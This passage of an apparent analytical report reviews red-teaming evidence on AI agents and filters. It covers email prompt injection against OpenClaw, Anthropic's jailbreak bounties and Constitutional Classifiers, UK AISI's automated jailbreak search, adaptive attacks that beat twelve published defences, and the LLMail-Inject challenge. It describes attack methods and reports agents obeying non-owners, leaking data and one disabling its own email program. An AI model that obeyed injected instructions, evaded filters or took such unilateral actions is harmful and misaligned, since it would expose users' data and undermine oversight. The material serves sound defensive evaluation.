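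The row for experts matters most to someone with a valuable secret. The 0.15% bound applies to the average success rate of everyone who entered, and a skilled attacker isn't an average entrant. Suppose 1,990 of the 2,000 senders had no chance of getting the file and the other ten were experts with a 20% chance each. The average success rate would be 0.1%, which is within the bound. The chance that all ten experts fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a record of no successes wouldn't be surprising, but the next expert to try would still have a 20% chance.

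Even a million more failed emails from beginners would push the upper bound on beginners' success rate close to zero without changing the bound for experts. It's also unclear from the record how many experts tried. The prize gave them little reason to, and someone with a new and reliable method might well have preferred to keep it secret.

The bound also applies only to the conditions under which Irarrázaval collected the emails. If Fiu had replied, or had not written itself a note about a security exercise, *p* could have been different, and the formula cannot be used to estimate by how much.

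Even a success rate of 0.05% might not be comforting. At that rate, an attacker who sent one email to each of 220,000 assistants set up exactly like Fiu could expect to get into 110 of them. Nothing suggests that the true rate is that high, but zero successes in about 6,000 attempts doesn't rule it out.

### Other tests of OpenClaw

Other researchers attacked OpenClaw in the same few months and succeeded far more often. They gave the attacker more to work with, and their goal was usually something other than obtaining a secret file.

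The closest comparison is the April study by Wang, Tu and colleagues, because Opus 4.6 was one of the four models it tested. They connected OpenClaw to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini, and wrote twelve scenarios in which the agent could leak private data or do something hard to undo, such as issuing a refund or deleting files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation, and they checked for outside proof, such as an email arriving at the target address.

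Without preparation, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in six of sixty runs (10%). When the researchers first tampered with the files holding the agent's memories, operating rules or add-on programs, the success rate rose to between 33.1% and 55.4%, depending on which they changed.

This test assumed an attacker with much better access than Fiu's attackers had. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, one of the channels on which OpenClaw takes orders from its owner, whereas Fiu's attackers were strangers, and Fiu had written instructions to distrust their emails. Hackmyclaw's win condition also doesn't cover stored files. If an entrant had planted a false note in Fiu's memory and done nothing more, the public count would have included the attempt as a failure.

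The study does support Irarrázaval's view that the model matters. Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models under every condition. The untampered rates for the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) ranged from 25% to 36.7%.

Another April study, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), examined the software around the model, using 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five related products. The cases covered thirteen kinds of attack, from scouting a network to stealing credentials and disrupting a business. The researchers concluded that all six systems carried substantial risk. On average, more than 65% of the scouting attacks succeeded.

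Their main comparisons paired OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini, a small model, and with Kimi K2.5. A variant called QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker relative of Opus 4.6, and another called AutoClaw ran on the Chinese model GLM-4.6V. None of these pairings used Opus 4.6 itself. In the data theft category, the closest to the attempts on Fiu's secret file, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini, 20% with Kimi K2.5, and 80% against QClaw. The 205 cases are split among thirteen categories, about sixteen each on average, so one case can move a rate by several percentage points. The 0% is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than Fiu's record.

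The surrounding software made a large difference even when the model stayed the same. Attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded 8.33% of the time when Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenClaw and 66.67% when it ran in KimiClaw, a cloud service built on OpenClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the way KimiClaw links tools together and carries on through long tasks. Fiu's record therefore applies to one model in one set-up, and someone who installs Opus 4.6 in a different product can't assume it will resist attacks as well.

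In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) come nearest to the contest that Irarrázaval said he would run with more money. They set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a chat server and free use of the command line. For two weeks in February, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, mostly through conversation, so they could see how an agent responded and try something else. They documented eleven failures, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and in one instance lost partial control of the system. One agent disabled its own email program in a dispute over confidentiality, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

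Four of those six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Opus 4.6, so the eleven cases are not a record of how Opus 4.6 behaves. The researchers also describe attempts that failed, including some at social engineering. Still, twenty people who could converse with the agents over two weeks found many more faults than 2,000 people with three emails each, though the twenty could also count any fault they found.

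One result does involve the same framework, model and route. On 18 February, the second day of the Hacker News discussion, veganmosfet reported in hentrep's thread a successful prompt injection by email against OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. In the series that includes veganmosfet (2026), *BrokenClaw Part 7*, the researcher had a different goal, to run code on the assistant's machine, which would usually also give access to any secret file. The series also found in June that the newer Opus 4.8 could be made to allow code execution. The conditions differed too, because veganmosfet worked on a private installation and could watch what each attempt did, and the agent was not made more cautious by attacks from many strangers.

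## Anthropic's jailbreak challenges and a later automated attack

Irarrázaval left filters out of his challenge to test the model itself. Anthropic has run two well-known challenges that did test filters, in which people tried to get a guarded version of Claude to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first, a private bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months. In the second, a public demo in February 2025, four entrants cleared every level within a week. A year later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced that its automated attack had beaten a later version of the filters.

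### How the filters work

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what users may and may not get from the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The research paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, explains how the company turns such rules into filters. A language model writes large numbers of example requests and replies, some permitted and some forbidden. The researchers translate these, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train additional copies of Claude to distinguish permitted examples from forbidden ones.

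One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the reply as the model writes it and repeatedly estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. Claude is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has to get past the model and both classifiers.

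Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because the attacker it has in mind is someone without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process. Sharma and colleagues argue that this person would need detailed help with most of the steps. The help would also have to be reliable, because a non-expert can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A universal jailbreak would provide this help by effectively removing the safeguards.

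### The private bounty

Anthropic ran the first challenge through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions to work on, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a report.

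An automatic grader compared each answer with what a version of Claude without safeguards would give, and passed it if it scored at least half as many points. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, find out which answers had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate that Sharma and colleagues made from usage logs. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours, which they warn could make it too high.

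The prototype that withstood the attacks would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the result is evidence that a very strict filter can stop these attackers, but much weaker evidence that a usable one can.

One report appeared to describe a winning attack. Because of a programming error, the system kept sending up to 128 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic attributed this to the surrounding software and did not count it as a universal jailbreak. That makes sense for measuring the classifier, but a malicious user would still have got the answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teams should test the surrounding software too.

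A filter also gives no protection where it is not switched on, and a contest to attack the filter cannot find such gaps. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed a gap that lasted 11 months.

### The public demo

By early 2025 Anthropic had updated its classifiers to be much less strict. It tested them on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. The prompts included attacks designed to get round classifiers, but nobody adjusted them when they failed. The updated classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though they added 23.7% to computing costs.

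The public demo ran from 3 to 10 February. Entrants had to pass eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The company announced no prize at the start, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

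No entrant cleared all the levels in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. One, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another entrant's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the entrant had to supply parts of one answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time.

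The breaks came after both the prize announcement and several days of practice, so the timing can't show how much the money mattered. It also doesn't show that the filters would usually last five days, since someone with a real reason to break them wouldn't be limited to 3–10 February.

People spent a broadly similar number of hours on each challenge, but the private bounty covered more kinds of weapon, used a far stricter filter and gave participants much less feedback. Any of these differences could explain why only the public demo produced a universal jailbreak. Later summaries don't always distinguish the two challenges. In its 2026 account of the next generation of filters, Anthropic wrote that it had run "a bug bounty program" in which people found one universal jailbreak, but that jailbreak came from the public demo.

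### How the win condition changes the headline

The same attempts produce very different headlines depending on what counts as a win.

| Challenge | What counts as a win | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | One report answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | None |
| Private bounty | One report answers more than six of the ten in at least half the detail | 9 reports |
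| Private bounty | One report answers more than five of the ten in similar detail to an unguarded model | None |
| Public demo | Passing the first level | 339 people |
| Public demo | Passing all eight levels by any method | 4 entrants |
| Public demo | Passing all eight levels with a universal jailbreak | 1 entrant, or 2 with the borderline case |

The row with nine reports matters most. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, not all of them. The paper's abstract says that nobody matched an unguarded model's level of detail on most questions, and the results section says that nobody reached half that detail on all ten. Both are true, but a rule requiring half the detail on most questions would have produced several winners.

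Sharma and colleagues have good reason not to be too alarmed by those nine reports, because they found that participants in the most successful ones had mainly exploited the grading. Very long answers, for instance, could earn points through volume even when much of the content was irrelevant. The researchers think many of these answers were far less useful than their scores suggest. This is not surprising, since participants were paid for points, but it means the contest partly measured how easily the grading could be exploited.

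The 339 in the table is both the number of people who passed the first level and the number of participants Anthropic reports, so it seems to leave out anyone who tried and never passed a level. If so, the success rate among all entrants was lower than 4 in 339. The first level wasn't very hard. Its question was about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, and Willison found that the model DeepSeek R1 answered it readily.

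In a post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model that can serve as a reply. Suppose a process has *N* steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, which was the best any participant managed. If the steps are independent and the attacker needs a detailed answer to every one, the chance of getting them all is

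0.6^*N*.

That is about 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The paper's own version also allows for partial answers but still suggests that the filters could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude.

The weak point is the assumption that the attacker needs the model for every step. On the same figures, a trained chemist who is stuck on one step and can look up the rest elsewhere has a 60% chance of success. The questions also varied in difficulty. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the most resistant question, while more than thirty contained one to the easiest. So Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks is reasonable when the attacker is a novice, but Willison's objection is serious when the attacker already knows most of what they need.

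Anthropic has since moved some way towards Willison's position, at least for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. Its draft severity scale includes universality as one of four scored factors rather than a requirement. A narrow or unreliable jailbreak can still get a high rating if it produces something dangerous enough, such as a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

### Errors in the grading, and conditions that favoured attackers

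In the public demo, Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that running all submissions to the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. Most people who ran into the problem resubmitted.

These errors probably made little difference to the final count. They mattered most for anyone who had nearly finished, and Anthropic re-graded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. Still, a count of breaks depends on the grader as well as the defence, and a grader that refuses to read dangerous material will tend to miss successful attacks.

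Anthropic says the demo was easier for attackers than real misuse would be, and gives two reasons. First, entrants learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions and see what happened, which is slow and difficult. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study a fixed target. In normal use, it could find and investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filters, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

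Both points are fair, but other conditions made the demo harder than real misuse. An entrant had to get the model to answer all eight of Anthropic's questions in a week, while a criminal can choose the questions and take as long as needed. A criminal would also have no reason to report a jailbreak that worked.

### The automated attack

Government specialists found more universal jailbreaks during 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several versions of the classifiers. One of the universal jailbreaks they found led Anthropic to restructure its defences instead of just blocking that attack.

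These testers had far better access than anyone in the two challenges. They could practise on unprotected models, read internal documents about the safeguards and see how the classifiers scored each attempt. Anthropic concluded that bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses.

The attack that UK AISI announced in February 2026 needed much less information. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report that their program learned only whether the system had blocked each query. They aimed the program at the biological-weapons filters that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. The search took 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

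The researchers then tested the resulting attack on questions not used to develop it. They scored the answers for specific technical details. Excluding empty replies, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and simple further prompting raised it to 68%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten these classifiers without inside information. A similar attack on the filter that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries.

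The $330 covers only the final search, and the method took months of research and development. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The attack also targeted only the classifiers. The team got past Claude's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found, and says this step is much easier than beating the classifiers.

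The accounts were also exempt from bans. The search triggered the filters very many times, and Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this would get ordinary accounts banned on many systems.

The attack doesn't overturn the public demo's result, because it targeted different filters on a different model nine months later, and the demo had already produced a universal jailbreak. It also doesn't show that a beginner with $330 could do the same. Davies and colleagues note that the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets.

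The automated attack does undermine the use of human hours as a measure of how hard a system is to break. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours makes a break look rare and expensive. The automated search made more than twice as many attempts as everyone in the demo put together, for less than the price of three hours of work by Schneier's 1998 cryptanalyst. Building the method took expertise, but each further search is cheap. Davies and colleagues also warn that weak automated attacks can give defenders false confidence, because a search may fail only because it was poor.

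### Bans and monitoring

Account bans could make a search like this much harder. Suppose the filters blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed an account after 100 blocked messages. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts. The half and the 100 are invented, as UK AISI doesn't say how many queries the filters blocked. Opening that many accounts without being noticed is a different and possibly harder problem than finding a jailbreak.

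Bans are less useful once an attacker has found a working jailbreak. Using it triggers the filters much less often than searching for it does, and the attacker could share it with people who have never triggered a warning. Attackers could also do some of their searching on another company's system, if the resulting jailbreak worked on the target.

For these reasons, UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations instead of judging each one alone. Anthropic already runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. UK AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing it, and both developed specific countermeasures.

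A challenge normally leaves these defences out. Organisers want people to keep attacking, so they can't ban everyone who sets off an alarm, and in the demo Anthropic deliberately didn't respond to the attacks it saw. The result can therefore make the live service look weaker than it is. But a company that relies on bans and monitoring also needs evidence that they work. Anthropic's standing bounty now lists testing its monitoring systems among its aims.

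### The standing bounty and the next generation of filters

More bounties followed the private one. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May it moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The current programme pays up to $35,000, covers only biological threats and admits people by application. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not describe a jailbreak publicly without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

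SDMI's entrants faced a similar restriction in 2000. The restriction is better justified here because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do serious harm. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic for the count of successful attacks, though it has published some unflattering counts.

The best source on Anthropic's jailbreak challenges is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares four designs that people attacked under broadly similar rules. The paper classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last two columns of the table show the number of universal jailbreaks, which had to get answers to all eight questions, and the share of ordinary traffic that each design refused.

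| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that uses little computation and monitors Claude's internal calculations as Claude writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which judges the reply together with the request. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. People attacked this version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

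This is a more useful result than the one from the 2024 prototype, because a filter that refuses one conversation in 2,000 is practical to sell. The evidence that it is harder to break than the older designs is thinner than it looks, though. If attackers had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as they did against the first design, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would be

4 × 198,000 / 695,000 ≈ 1.14.

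If the breaks are independent, the chance of finding none would then be *e*^(−1.14), or about 32%. At the first design's rate, the expected number of high-risk breaks would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. The final version may well be better, especially as its attackers had clearer instructions and a higher top payment, but these counts alone don't establish that it is.

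According to the paper, the people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the first design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That average is a better guide than total hours to how long a capable attacker needs.

Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreaks in the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues say that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI probably didn't attack the final version, because the filters it attacked were dated four days before Anthropic began trying that version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic on 1 December 2025.

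Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce over-refusal, while still blocking work in fields such as virology that could be used for harm. The model's launch figure of over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak dates from June, before this change.

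## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Anthropic tested its filters on a fixed set of jailbreaks before the public demo. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers who publish defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection usually test them in much the same way. The fourteen-person team, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

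### The defences and their original tests

The twelve defences take four approaches. Three change the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate the user's request from outside material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after that material, and RPO adds text that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that label text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a check the attacker presumably doesn't know about. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

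Some of the designers had tested against a fixed set of attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains prewritten injections. Others had used a ready-made attack program with a small budget and hadn't adapted it to the defence. Data Sentinel's designers did try some attacks that adapted by simple rules, and their detector caught almost all of them.

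Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. For the eight defences they tested on AgentDojo, they used a search program. A language model wrote an injection, the program tried it on the defended agent, and another model scored the result. The first model then used earlier attempts and their scores to write new ones, up to 800 per case. For the other four defences, they mainly used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for attempts that came closer to success.

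The paper's main chart compares the results with those of the older, weaker attacks. These are the figures that Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, lists from it:

| Defence | Approach | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
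| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

"Most" is accurate, but only narrowly. Seven of the twelve defences have a static figure below 10%, and seven have an adaptive figure above 90%. Data Sentinel's 80% is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which is about what an undefended model would score. The attack got past the defence in every case. For Model Armor, the paper's detailed results give a static rate of 28% on the same model, not 0%.

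PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues excluded systems such as CaMeL from the twelve because most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against them. These systems fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, and the researchers note that they suit only some tasks. The results are strong evidence against the kinds of defence tested but don't show that every possible defence fails.

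### From 1% to over 95%

The change was clearest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attack against these defences, the success rate was as low as 1%. The search program raised it above 95% for both. The table lists the results by model to show where the 1% came from. Each cell gives the success rate for the fixed attack, then for the search program.

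| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The old attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time with no added defence, so Spotlighting lowered the rate by just four percentage points. On Gemini it lowered the rate by two. Someone who saw only the 1% would probably have thought Spotlighting much more effective than it was, even against the old attack.

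The static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so they could not show whether either defence helped. In the adaptive test, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompt wording add no robustness, but this result is an exception. A gap of 28 points on 80 cases is unlikely to be sampling luck alone, although they ran the search only once per case and say its results vary a lot between runs. They also predict, plausibly, that a larger search budget would raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

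### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five of the defences: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, PromptGuard, Protect AI and MELON. The top scorer won $8,000, and each challenge had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack.

Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions during each attempt, and they learned at once whether they had succeeded. The people who attacked Irarrázaval's assistant by email had no comparable feedback.

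At least one person succeeded in every scenario in the comparison, whereas the static attack succeeded in none. The search program had attempted 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people may have tried each scenario, while the program had a single run, so these results don't show that a typical person beats the program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

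Success rates per attempt were far lower. Against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini they never exceeded 2.4%, and in one scenario they rounded to 0.0%. Publishing only those rates could have made the same models look secure.

Attempts often had a higher success rate with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is more likely because people reused attacks that had already worked on the undefended version than because the filter helped them. The prize for brevity also gave them a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of a successful attack, each of which would count as another success.

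### Why one test suite does not predict another

Suppose that attacks fall into ten families, and that a defence blocks nine of them completely and the tenth not at all. On a test suite containing only attacks from the nine blocked families, the attack success rate would be 0%, even if the suite contained a million attacks. The same defence would have an attack success rate of 100% on a suite containing only attacks from the tenth family.

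The rate on any suite is a weighted average,

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀,

where *p*ᵢ is the success rate of family *i* against the defence and *w*ᵢ is that family's share of the suite. Whoever writes the suite chooses the shares. With equal shares for all ten families, the rate would be 10%.

This average measures average-case robustness, which is how well a defence does against a particular mix of attacks. Worst-case robustness is how well it does against the best attack available, so it depends on the largest *p*ᵢ, here 100%. An attacker who doesn't know which family works can find it by trying one attack from each in random order, which takes 5.5 tries on average and at most ten. After that, the attacker can use the tenth family every time.

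If most real attackers copy well-known attacks, a defence's average result against those attacks is a reasonable guide to how many will get through. It is a poor guide to what happens when one attacker has a strong reason to get in. A test suite that covers every attack family would fix this, but nobody can write one because nobody has a complete list.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why so many defences fail against some kind of attack in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The defences they studied judge whether text resembles known injections, so an attacker can reword the text while keeping the same goal. They retested seven defences on a small model, and the worst-case attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. This may overstate the increase,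 because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. The explanation still seems right, and it suggests checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's request instead of checking how the text looks.

Suites can differ in the methods of attack, the attacker's goals, the entry points, the languages, the number of turns and the budget. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers only single text messages and leaves out longer conversations and agents. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 264 harmful requests and sent the results to eight models. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreak versions. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak versions. Maple and colleagues suggest that these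 models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which wouldn't help against one that looks different.

The attacker's goal can change which model looks safer. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested models on 21 scenarios and found similar overall attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Success also varied by entry point in tests of OpenClaw, where attacks that tampered with its stored files succeeded at least three times as often as those that didn't. A test suite written only in English gives no direct evidence about attacks in other languages.

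Jain and colleagues also found that 0–1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, compared with 8.3–19.0% when the attacker could see the replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. Some of that increase probably comes from having more chances. Fifteen independent tries at 1% each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies.

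The attacker's budget has a similar effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A success rate published without the number of attempts therefore means very little. *Fair ASR* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreak research, where many comparisons let each method use its own budget.

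Adaptive attacks had already broken published defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person barely notices. Attack programs find such changes using the classifier's gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences from a leading conference that year. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which stopped the standard attacks but left the weakness in place, and the researchers developed new attacks that could still exploit it. Defence designers then began testing against adaptive attacks of their own. In 2020 Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues broke thirteen defences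 that had come with such tests, so passing an adaptive test is not good evidence of robustness if the attack was weak. Carlini and Tramèr are also among the fourteen researchers who retested the language-model defences.

### LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to named defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge of the same name, which Microsoft and its partners built around adaptive attackers. From 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025, participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user hadn't asked for. To win, an attacker's email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and trigger exactly the right action. In some levels the assistant searched the mailbox for emails on a topic, so an attack could fail just because the search missed it.

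The challenge used five defences: Spotlighting, a commercial text classifier called Prompt Shield, a language model acting as a judge, a detector called TaskTracker that checks a model's internal calculations for signs that it has drifted from its task, and a combination of all four. With four scenarios and two models, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, this made 40 levels. Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, and they learned which steps of an attack had succeeded, but they couldn't read the assistant's replies.

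The 621 participants in the LLMail-Inject challenge, which had a $10,000 prize pool, made 370,724 attempts, and fewer than 1% succeeded. But the winner, a single person, solved 36 of the 40 levels, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, from Microsoft's security team, MSRC. The winner's score is a better guide to worst-case robustness than the overall success rate, which a company could truthfully have used to advertise a system that stops over 99% of attacks by people who know its defences.

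Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid relying on the rate per attempt because it depends heavily on where teams spend their effort. They also count the share of teams that eventually beat each defence and the number of times a team fails before its first success. The middle column below covers attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the scenario where participants had to extract a figure from another email. The last column averages over all scenarios and both models.

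| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average failures before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not given |

These figures are more useful to a defender than a single success rate. The judge didn't stop every team, but on average teams had to work nearly six times as long against it as against the classifier. The figures varied widely between teams, though.

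The combined defences did well partly because an email subtle enough to pass a filter is often too subtle to influence the model. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged made the model try to send a message, compared with only 4% of those that went unnoticed.

From March to April 2025 the organisers ran another round, with improved defences and a list that blocked earlier successful attacks and close rewordings of them. Participants made 90,916 attempts. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by all the defences combined. This is better evidence than most reports of no successful attacks, since the attackers knew the defences and had feedback. But the round lasted only five weeks, had a $6,000 prize pool and tested one kind of goal. The organisers also changed so many parts at once that they can't say which helped.

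The contest attacks can also be reused as a static test suite, and they succeed far more often than the attacks in older suites. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on MetaSecAlign and GPT-5, neither of which had been in the contest. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was below 5% on existing benchmarks and 32% on this suite, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. Against GPT-5, the rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks to about 23%. Nobody had adapted the replayed attacks to either model, so even these higher static rates may underestimate how often adapted attacks would succeed.

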